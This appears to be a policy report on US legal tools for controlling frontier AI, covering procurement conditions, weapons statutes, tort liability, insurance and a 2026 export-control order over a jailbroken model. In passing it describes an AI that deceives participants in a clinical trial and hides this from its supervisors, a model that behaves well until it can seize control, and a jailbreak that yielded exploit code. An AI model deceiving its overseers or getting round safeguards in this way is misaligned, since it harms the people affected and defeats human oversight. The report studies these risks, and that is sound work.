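The government can also set conditions for companies that sell to it. Under the main federal procurement law, the president can issue policies on how agencies buy goods and services. Courts generally apply a lenient standard, upholding a condition if it has a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. For example, federal contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners already require suppliers to track and report ozone-depleting chemicals.

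LawAI suggests adding an AI clause that would require any company seeking federal contracts to follow specified practices when training a frontier model. The company could not release an advanced model until experts had certified it as safe. Of the options here, this comes closest to combining a required test with a power to hold back a release. It could apply to any danger the government chose to list, including a model's tendency to act against its developer's wishes.

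A company can avoid such a clause by giving up federal work. The government could limit this by forbidding its contractors to do business with firms that ignore the conditions. A developer that refused federal money might then lose access to computing power it rents from a federal contractor. LawAI calls this idea novel and aggressive but expects courts would uphold it.

Federal contracts matter to these companies. In August 2026, technology companies were proposing safety measures to the White House to keep their contracts, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The measures were secret, so outsiders could not judge how strict they were or whether a company that broke its promises would lose any business.

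### Nuclear secrets and pathogens

The Atomic Energy Act prohibits disclosing "Restricted Data", which includes information about how to design, make or use atomic weapons. A capable enough model might work out such information from public sources. The Energy Department could issue regulations that treat any model that fails certain safety criteria as likely to produce Restricted Data, so its developer would need a permit. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a violation before it happens.

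This would base licensing on what a model can do, which is rare in existing law. But it would cover only nuclear weapons. The government might also struggle to show in advance that a developer had reason to expect someone to use its model against the United States, and developers could object on free-speech grounds. LawAI considers this use somewhat unlikely without new legislation.

The biological weapons statute makes it a crime to knowingly develop such a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation do so, and lets the government sue to stop such conduct. Officials could argue that a company releasing a model useful to weapon-makers is knowingly helping them. A similar law on chemical weapons goes slightly further by also letting the government sue over preparation for a crime. LawAI found no precedent for using either law against the maker of a tool that other people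 might misuse.

If this law is used alone, the word "knowingly" could discourage the tests that people worried about catastrophe want. A developer that released a model after tests showed it gives expert help with pathogens would have a weak defense, while one that never ran the tests could more easily claim ignorance.

Another set of rules controls who may hold dangerous pathogens. Congress strengthened them after the 2001 anthrax letters and told the Department of Health and Human Services to set up safeguards that "prevent access" to listed pathogens and toxins for use in terrorism or other crimes. One law-journal article argues that this wording would let the department require DNA-synthesis companies to screen their orders. Applying it to AI models that help people design or make a pathogen would require a much broader reading. The department appears to read its power narrowly, and LawAI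 expects courts would reject a licensing system based on this provision alone.

### One test before one release

Suppose an official learns that an American developer will release a new model in six weeks. The official wants government scientists to check whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and wants the developer to delay the release until the results are in. The developer refuses.

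Under Section 705, the official could demand any relevant test results the company already has, and records showing whether it ever looked for this danger. If the company had run no tests, the official might argue that the right to inspect its property allows government scientists to test the model themselves. Even if a judge agreed, Section 705 would not stop the company from releasing the model immediately.

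The official could also try Title I. The government can require companies to accept contracts for services, so it might place a priority order for the test itself, which the developer would have to complete ahead of other customers' work. This would be a strange use of the power, since officials have normally used it to obtain supplies. The order would produce a test result, but it would not by itself forbid the developer from releasing the model.

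The table separates the two things that the official wants.

| Legal power | Could it order the test? | Could it delay the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Perhaps, as an inspection | No |
| Title I | Perhaps, as a priority contract | Only through an untried use of allocations |
| Section 708 | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| International emergency law | Yes, before sales abroad | Abroad only |
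| Section 606(c) | No | Perhaps, by closing data centres |
| Procurement conditions | Yes, if the developer wants federal work | Yes, if the developer wants federal work |
| Atomic Energy Act | No, it covers nuclear weapons | No, it covers nuclear weapons |
| Biological weapons statute | No | Only with proof of knowing assistance |
| Rules on access to pathogens | Only on a very broad reading | Only on a very broad reading |

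Procurement conditions look best in the table, but six weeks is probably too short to rewrite federal contract rules. The conditions would help only if the developer had already signed a contract containing the right clause. The emergency law could work faster if the president was willing to declare an emergency over foreign bioterrorism or rely on an existing emergency that fitted. Export controls can also take effect quickly, but they don't require anyone to test a model.

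A president could combine several of these powers, for example by using section 705 to get information about the model, emergency law to block foreign sales, and the threat of lost contracts to secure the developer's cooperation. Most companies would probably give in. But a company that cared little about federal work or foreign customers could refuse, and the president would have to rely on a legal theory that no court had approved.

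The June 2026 executive order on early access to frontier models gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Older laws might still have supported a compulsory version, and the White House might simply have preferred a voluntary one. But the order gave the official in this example nothing to enforce against a developer that refused.

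## The view that liability makes developers guard against catastrophe

Under injury law, a company that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a financial reason to look for dangers before release and to hold back a model that seems too risky. On this view, the prospect of large enough damages could make even an unwilling developer test for catastrophic dangers, something officials would struggle to order under older laws.

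The relevant rules are in tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which people sue over injuries. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the only existing legal institution that governs AI development in any general way. Developers already face many claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, OpenAI faced eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

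### What an injured person must prove

If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the patient's family would probably sue the developer for negligence, the only tort claim that clearly applies to AI developers today. Besides the injury, the family would have to prove three things.

- Duty: the developer owed the patient reasonable care. Companies generally owe this to anyone they could foreseeably injure physically. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm, so an AI-caused failure of payment systems that cost businesses billions might leave them with no claim.
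- Breach: the developer fell short of reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that its competitors run.
- Causation: the model contributed to the death, and so did the developer's carelessness. If the developer skipped a test, the family must show that the test would have found the problem and changed what the company released.

Foreseeability also limits liability, because a company usually pays only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable company would have anticipated.

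RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer that Ramakrishnan co-wrote, found that developers face considerable exposure to liability under U.S. tort law, particularly if they neglect rigorous safety procedures. They can reduce that exposure by taking more care.

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. The owner must pay even after taking reasonable precautions, because keeping a tiger is "abnormally dangerous". Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems the same way.

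Courts might well refuse to hold AI developers strictly liable for carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity. They have generally declined to apply this rule to companies that sell dangerous items, such as guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. The rule also doesn't usually cover activities in common use, and Ramakrishnan expects models with dangerous abilities to become more common.

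Weil thinks strict liability is necessary because negligence law has a gap when nobody knows how to make a model safe. The developer may have taken every reasonable precaution, and Weil doubts that courts would count withholding the model as one. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could reach the same conclusion about a model. If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence law already gives a developer some reason not to release a model it can't control.

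### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. It helps plaintiffs in AI cases only if the model counts as a product rather than a service.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's suit against Character Technologies over her 14-year-old's suicide to proceed. The judge treated the company's chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas its characters expressed. The case settled before an appeals court could review that ruling. Ramakrishnan noted in 2026 that no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product.

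According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, courts have also rejected the defence that Section 230 covers chatbots. Section 230 is the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

These rulings matter less for catastrophic risk than for injuries to individual users. Product liability generally depends on a company selling or distributing something, so it wouldn't cover a model that escaped during internal testing or was stolen. It may not cover many free releases of model weights either, though negligence can cover all three cases.

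A broad version of product liability might discourage safeguards. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) considers the rule that a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker intended. Under this rule, a filter meant to block harmful content malfunctions whenever it lets some through, however well designed it is. The developer would then be strictly liable for the filter's failure, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

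### A company cannot pay more than it owns

Even under a perfect rule about fault, a developer can lose no more than it is worth, so liability can't make it bear the full cost of a larger harm. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its own expected cost is only $1 billion, and other people bear the remaining $9 billion.

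Now suppose the developer could halve the risk with a testing programme that costs $3 billion. The programme would save society an expected $5 billion, so it is worth running. But it would save the developer only $500 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip it.

The actual gap could be larger, because much of an AI company's market value depends on expected future profits and might disappear after a catastrophe, leaving little for the victims to collect. Insurance would add only a small amount. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could cover, but that is only 0.2% of the harm in this example. After the worst catastrophes, there would be no court to award damages and perhaps nobody left to sue.

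Negligence handles this problem somewhat better than strict liability, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If the testing programme would convince a jury that the developer had been careful, it would save the developer the whole $1 billion rather than half, but that still wouldn't justify spending $3 billion.

Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence partly for this reason, concedes that the prospect of insolvency weakens both rules. That prospect might also make a company more reckless. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment for a disaster it caused has little left to lose, so it might rush out a risky new model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

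### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer had risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. Courts can sometimes award such damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensating the victim.

Suppose the model in the earlier example also has a 10% chance of causing such an accident. If a court would then award $90 billion in extra damages, which the company could afford, the developer's expected cost rises by $9 billion, the amount that was missing. If the testing programme halved the risk of catastrophe, the court should halve the award too. The programme would then save the developer $5 billion in expected costs, so spending $3 billion on it would make sense.

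*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Dividing that amount among the participants would give each another $20 million.

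The remedy depends on smaller accidents being reasonably likely. In the invented example, a 0.5% chance of one would require an award of $1.8 trillion, more than the developer owns. With those figures, the remedy falls short once the chance drops below about 0.9%. Weil accepts that liability would work poorly if developers expected few such accidents. A model that behaved well until it could seize control might cause none beforehand, so the remedy is weakest against one of the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

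Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by training a model to avoid detectable fraud without removing whatever made it deceptive. In a discussion below *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil answers that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. That would fix the incentive in principle, but juries would have to make another very difficult estimate.

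An economic model by Chen and co-authors partly supports Weil. In the model, society can be better off if companies have to pay more than the actual harm when they cause ordinary losses. But when companies can direct research at reducing extreme risks, liability can't produce the best outcome, and regulation that limits those risks may do better.

### Whether judges would go along

Judges would have to change several rules to award damages of this kind. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove after an AI accident. Weil argues that state courts can drop this requirement, since the award is meant to discourage risks that compensation alone doesn't discourage.

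The US Constitution is a harder obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process. In Weil's clinical trial, the multiple is 200. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, and in 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage to the plaintiff. But in 2007 the Court ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A jury that made a developer pay punitive damages for a catastrophe that might have killed strangers would come very close to doing that.

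*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that the proposal would require a major change throughout tort law. In his own summary, Weil concedes that no precedent bases punitive damages on risks that never materialised and that courts cannot make an exception for AI alone, and he considers legislation the likelier route. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Existing tort law can make developers pay for many accidents, but the most developed answer to the limited-assets problem probably needs a new statute.

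Even with a statute, a jury would have to estimate the risk. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award in the invented example would fall from $90 billion to $9 billion, and experts could easily disagree by that much. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates, at least implicitly, and must make them earlier, while a jury can learn from a system that has already failed.

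Regulation doesn't avoid the uncertainty either, but a regulator can require a test for dangerous abilities without first putting a dollar value on human extinction, as a jury would have to. The developer would also have to guess the jury's figure years in advance for it to affect safety spending. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* doubts that such a noisy signal would make companies much more careful.

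### What insurers would do

Insurance could make developers pay for risk before an accident happens. An insurer that would have to pay claims against a developer has reason to inspect the developer's safety work and charge more if the work is poor. Weil wants laws that require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. Under those laws, a developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover the model or raised enough capital to cover itself.

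In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to do a poor job of getting AI developers to guard against catastrophe, because they did a poor job of getting companies to guard against cyberattacks. Companies seldom reported attacks, so insurers lacked data on how often they happened and what they cost. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. They judged customers mainly by questionnaires and set most prices by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. The lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged written findings that a plaintiff might later use.

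Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes a more favourable view of cyber insurance. It credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, in which users confirm a login in a second way, standard practice. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which security measures work best. Start-ups are already competing to help insurers price AI risk. They may do well with frequent failures, such as chatbots giving customers wrong prices, because insurers can learn from many claims, but there is no such record for catastrophes.

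Insurers can also refuse to cover the largest risks by excluding a whole category of loss, and Tech Policy Press describes a move away from AI coverage. Some developers might then slow down, since they would bear the loss themselves. But a loss beyond what a developer owns wouldn't affect its decisions, with or without the exclusion. Some states, including California and New York, bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so insurers there would have little reason to price the near misses that matter most to Weil.

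*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) suggests copying nuclear power, where operators must carry insurance but the law caps what they owe. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but Weil objects that it would leave developers with no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the capped amount. Nuclear regulators know how to make a power plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

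### Slow courts and private settlements

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement. They therefore produce few rulings that other companies can use as guidance. The Character Technologies case took more than a year to settle, and AI companies released several generations of frontier models in that time.

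Weil replies that expecting to pay changes a company's behaviour, and that a company can expect to pay before any court has ruled. A settlement costs money too. But courts can't announce their rules in advance, which is another reason Weil prefers legislation. If AI advances quickly, a developer may have made its most dangerous decisions before the first relevant appeal is over.

### When someone else misuses the model

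In many imagined catastrophes, a terrorist or criminal causes the harm, and the developer will say that this person alone is responsible. OpenAI has made a similar argument about the Florida State University shooting. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

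Under a long-standing rule, a careless company remains liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless. A developer that tests its models for help with biological weapons can hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it released a model's weights and terrorists used a modified version of the model to build a biological weapon.

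Proving which model the terrorists had used would be harder. A developer can keep records when users reach a model through its servers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model privately without leaving such records. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can therefore reduce its chance of losing a lawsuit by publishing the weights, which is the more dangerous kind of release. Negligence law limits this incentive, because a jury can hold a reckless release against the developer.

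Some harms are too indirect to support any legal claim. Weil accepts that a company wouldn't be liable if its release led a competitor to cut safety testing and the competitor's model then caused a disaster.

### Whether the fear of paying leads to testing

Lawsuits already involve disputes over testing. The parents of the 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release a model before Google's. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. A company that expects to make this defence has good reason to test its models and keep the results.

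But test results can also count against a developer, as they could under the biological weapons statute. In an injury suit, proof that a developer knew of a danger could expose it to punitive damages and help victims prove causation. Makers of toxic substances have long had reason not to study their own products too closely. Regulators often counteract this by requiring tests or disclosure, but AI developers face far fewer such requirements.

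Liability gives developers reasons both to run safety tests and to avoid them, and which is stronger probably depends on the test. A developer that skips a test all its competitors run will look careless, so liability should encourage tests that are already standard. It does much less to encourage a test nobody has tried, because skipping it looks normal and a bad result would be damaging. Research into unfamiliar dangers, such as a model that deceives its evaluators, often involves untried tests.

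Ramakrishnan once had more confidence in tort law, and in a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article called it the best way to regulate AI and warned that detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks, with independent experts checking the work.

### Orders before anyone is hurt

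A private plaintiff could also ask a judge for an injunction that requires tests or blocks a release. The plaintiff would usually have to show a likely injury that money couldn't repair. Mass death is irreparable, but if its probability is 1 in 1,000, it is not likely in the ordinary sense, even though most people would consider that risk intolerable.

Federal courts also require a credible threat of harm to the person suing. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, until further safety reviews were complete. They feared it might destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court held that a speculative fear of future harm was not enough to let them sue. Someone suing to stop a frontier model would have better evidence, including developers' own warnings and test results, but would face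 the same objection.

State courts set their own rules, and some will stop a planned activity before it hurts anyone if the harm is close to certain. Several states also let people recover the cost of medical tests before they fall ill if a company has exposed them to a toxic substance. But in those cases the exposure has already happened, and the company pays to test the people rather than the product.

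A judge can order more after an injury. The Californian parents asked for an order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, end conversations about self-harm and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. If they won those terms, the audits could affect later models, but they would still be about self-harm. A plaintiff seeking an order to test models for biological weapons risks would probably need to have been hurt in an attack that a model had helped to plan.

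## Whether export controls can stop a frontier model

Courts rarely act before someone is injured, but the Commerce Department can act within hours. In June 2026 it used export controls against two Anthropic models three days after their release, although Anthropic knew of no harm caused by anyone bypassing their safeguards. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls to govern access to an AI model (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

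### From release to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and its filters blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

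On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The requirement therefore applied to a customer in Paris, a French exchange student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees.

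Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a suit over it. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The order quickly drew objections. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. In a June 18 letter, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what standard the department had applied, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application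 of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the controls on both models.

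| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Approved organisations |
| From July 1 | The general public | A set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Mythos came back before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. That order is consistent with export law, which mainly concerns who receives a product rather than how dangerous it is. Officials could check the short list of organisations that would receive Mythos, whereas Fable was meant for anyone with an account.

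### The disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account, in which export controls were a reluctant last resort. As Rozenshtein relates it, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

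Anthropic considered the same finding minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were simple, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. To test this last claim, Anthropic later gave the same tasks to several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its older Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated.

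Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a user who gets past the filters may reach only material that did not need blocking. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities, is far more serious, and Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable.

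Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most detailed public evidence. If it is right, suspending Fable took very little away from an attacker, who could have used another model for the same work. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so it can't rule out that someone more persistent would have reached the abilities Fable shares with Mythos by a similar method.

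The government's assessment is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since even strong safeguards might leave too much risk on a very dangerous model, but the department did not give Anthropic this explanation in its letter.

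Some observers suspected a political motive for the export order. After issuing an ultimatum in February over military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Whatever the motive, the lack of restrictions on those models matters most for catastrophic risk, because an attacker can switch to one of them.

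### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. This improved the model's safeguards without reducing its underlying abilities.

When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited three broader commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

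Anthropic published more specific commitments. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and to provide staff to help with the tests. It also promised computing power for government research and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

These promises extended work already under way. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported on the day of the order that Anthropic already had a pre-deployment testing partnership with CAISI. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped with the thousands of hours of testing that Fable's safeguards went through before launch. The government therefore used evidence from a private company to suspend a model that it had helped to test. Either those tests missed the weakness,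 or the testers and the officials who issued the order disagreed about how much it mattered.

A shared scale for judging jailbreaks might have helped, because officials who disagreed with an assessment would at least have had to say which score was wrong. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first measure.

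Anthropic objected that Lutnick had acted without a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. It did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through a long set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations. To defend the June order in court, the government would have needed to establish four things:

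1. The Regulations cover the models.
2. Anthropic "exports" a model when it lets a foreign person use it.
3. The department can impose a licence requirement by letter, without making a general rule.
4. The facts meet the conditions of the provisions that Lutnick cited.

The Commerce Department's power to restrict exports by letter is well established. An "is-informed" letter tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce does not publish these letters, which it has often used to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. But an order covering every foreign national in the world had no precedent, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

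The other three steps are much less certain. Whether the Regulations cover a model depends partly on the meaning of "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick never identified which items Fable and Mythos were necessary for.

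### Whether using a model exports it

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports an item when it sends it out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, if an American company gives controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in Texas on a work visa, that counts as an export to India.

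A Fable user receives much less than that engineer does. The user types a question, and a computer controlled by Anthropic or its cloud provider returns an answer. The model's weights never leave the server. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control.

The weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But a control on weights would not restrict ordinary customers, who never receive them. It would mainly restrict Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the weakness that worried the government.

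The model's answers are a second possibility. Instructions for a working cyberattack might count as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, but ordinary writing help would not. To justify blocking all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, so the legal case would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

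Remote access to a model is the hardest case to treat as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. Its sponsors would have had little reason to write it if the department clearly had that power.

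The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two objections. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. The Regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. The bureau therefore does not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

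This second objection answers what may be the government's best argument, which concerns distillation. A rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, so access might eventually give away much of what the weights contain. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay replies that if laborious copying doesn't make object code a release, it shouldn't make access to a model one either. That reply works well for the exchange student in Boston but less well for the customer in Paris, because the exclusion for object code applies only to releases inside the United States. For users abroad, the bureau's old opinions on remote software are the stronger objection.

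Rozenshtein called the order's legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. The Harvard essay is somewhat more skeptical, describing the order's legal backing as novel and uncertain. Timing explains some of the difference. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, and thought the models' answers might arguably count as technology. The letter named the two models but did not mention any type of answer, which weakens the most promising argument for controlling what customers can do. The government's case looks reasonable for foreign employees who handle the weights but poor for everyone else.

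### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Even if using a model counts as an export, the department still had to meet the conditions of the provisions in the letter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* (15 C.F.R. 744.22) lets the Commerce Department require a licence by letter if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will help military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The risk can be that one of their military intelligence services will obtain the item, or that someone will use it in work on weapons or other listed military equipment for such a service.

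Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the letter also covered people in Canada, Japan and every other friendly country. The government could argue that the rule covers "diversion" as well as direct use, and that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose as a Canadian customer online. That concern is sensible, but the argument would turn a rule about a short list of countries into a power over the whole world, which Mayer Brown says has no precedent.

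This licence requirement also came close to a ban, because officials must review applications under the rule with a presumption of denial. Anthropic could therefore expect to be refused unless it gave strong reasons for an exception.

The other provision was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and it expressly allows interim controls by letter. The provision fits a new AI model more naturally than the military intelligence rule does, and it does not depend on a list of hostile countries.

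However, the Secretary can use it only for technology the government has already identified through a process earlier in the same section. According to the text published by FindLaw, the president leads that process, several departments take part and the public must have a chance to comment. Officials must also consider how controls would affect the technology's development in the United States. In their June letter, the four House members asked whether the department had done this before naming Fable and Mythos.

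The Secretary also cannot use section 4817 to control anything covered by the exemption for "informational materials" in the emergency law that presidents use for sanctions. The Harvard essay omits this limit and says that export rules lack the exemption. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, section 4817 could not support the order.

### The missing interagency review

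At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said it hadn't needed to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler said is-informed letters don't require their formal approval.

That is a good answer for the rule on military intelligence, which mentions no such review. It is weaker for section 4817, because there, before any letter goes out, the government uses the interagency process to decide which technologies the Secretary may control. Kessler's comparison between letters and licences leaves open whether anyone had identified Anthropic's models through that process.

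Skipping the review made the order fast, which would be valuable in an emergency, such as a model that could help someone attack hospitals that weekend. But the other departments might have caught mistakes. Some of them know more about cyberattacks than an export bureau does, and they could have asked whether other models produced the same results before hundreds of millions of people lost access. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy now came from private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for everyone.

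### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

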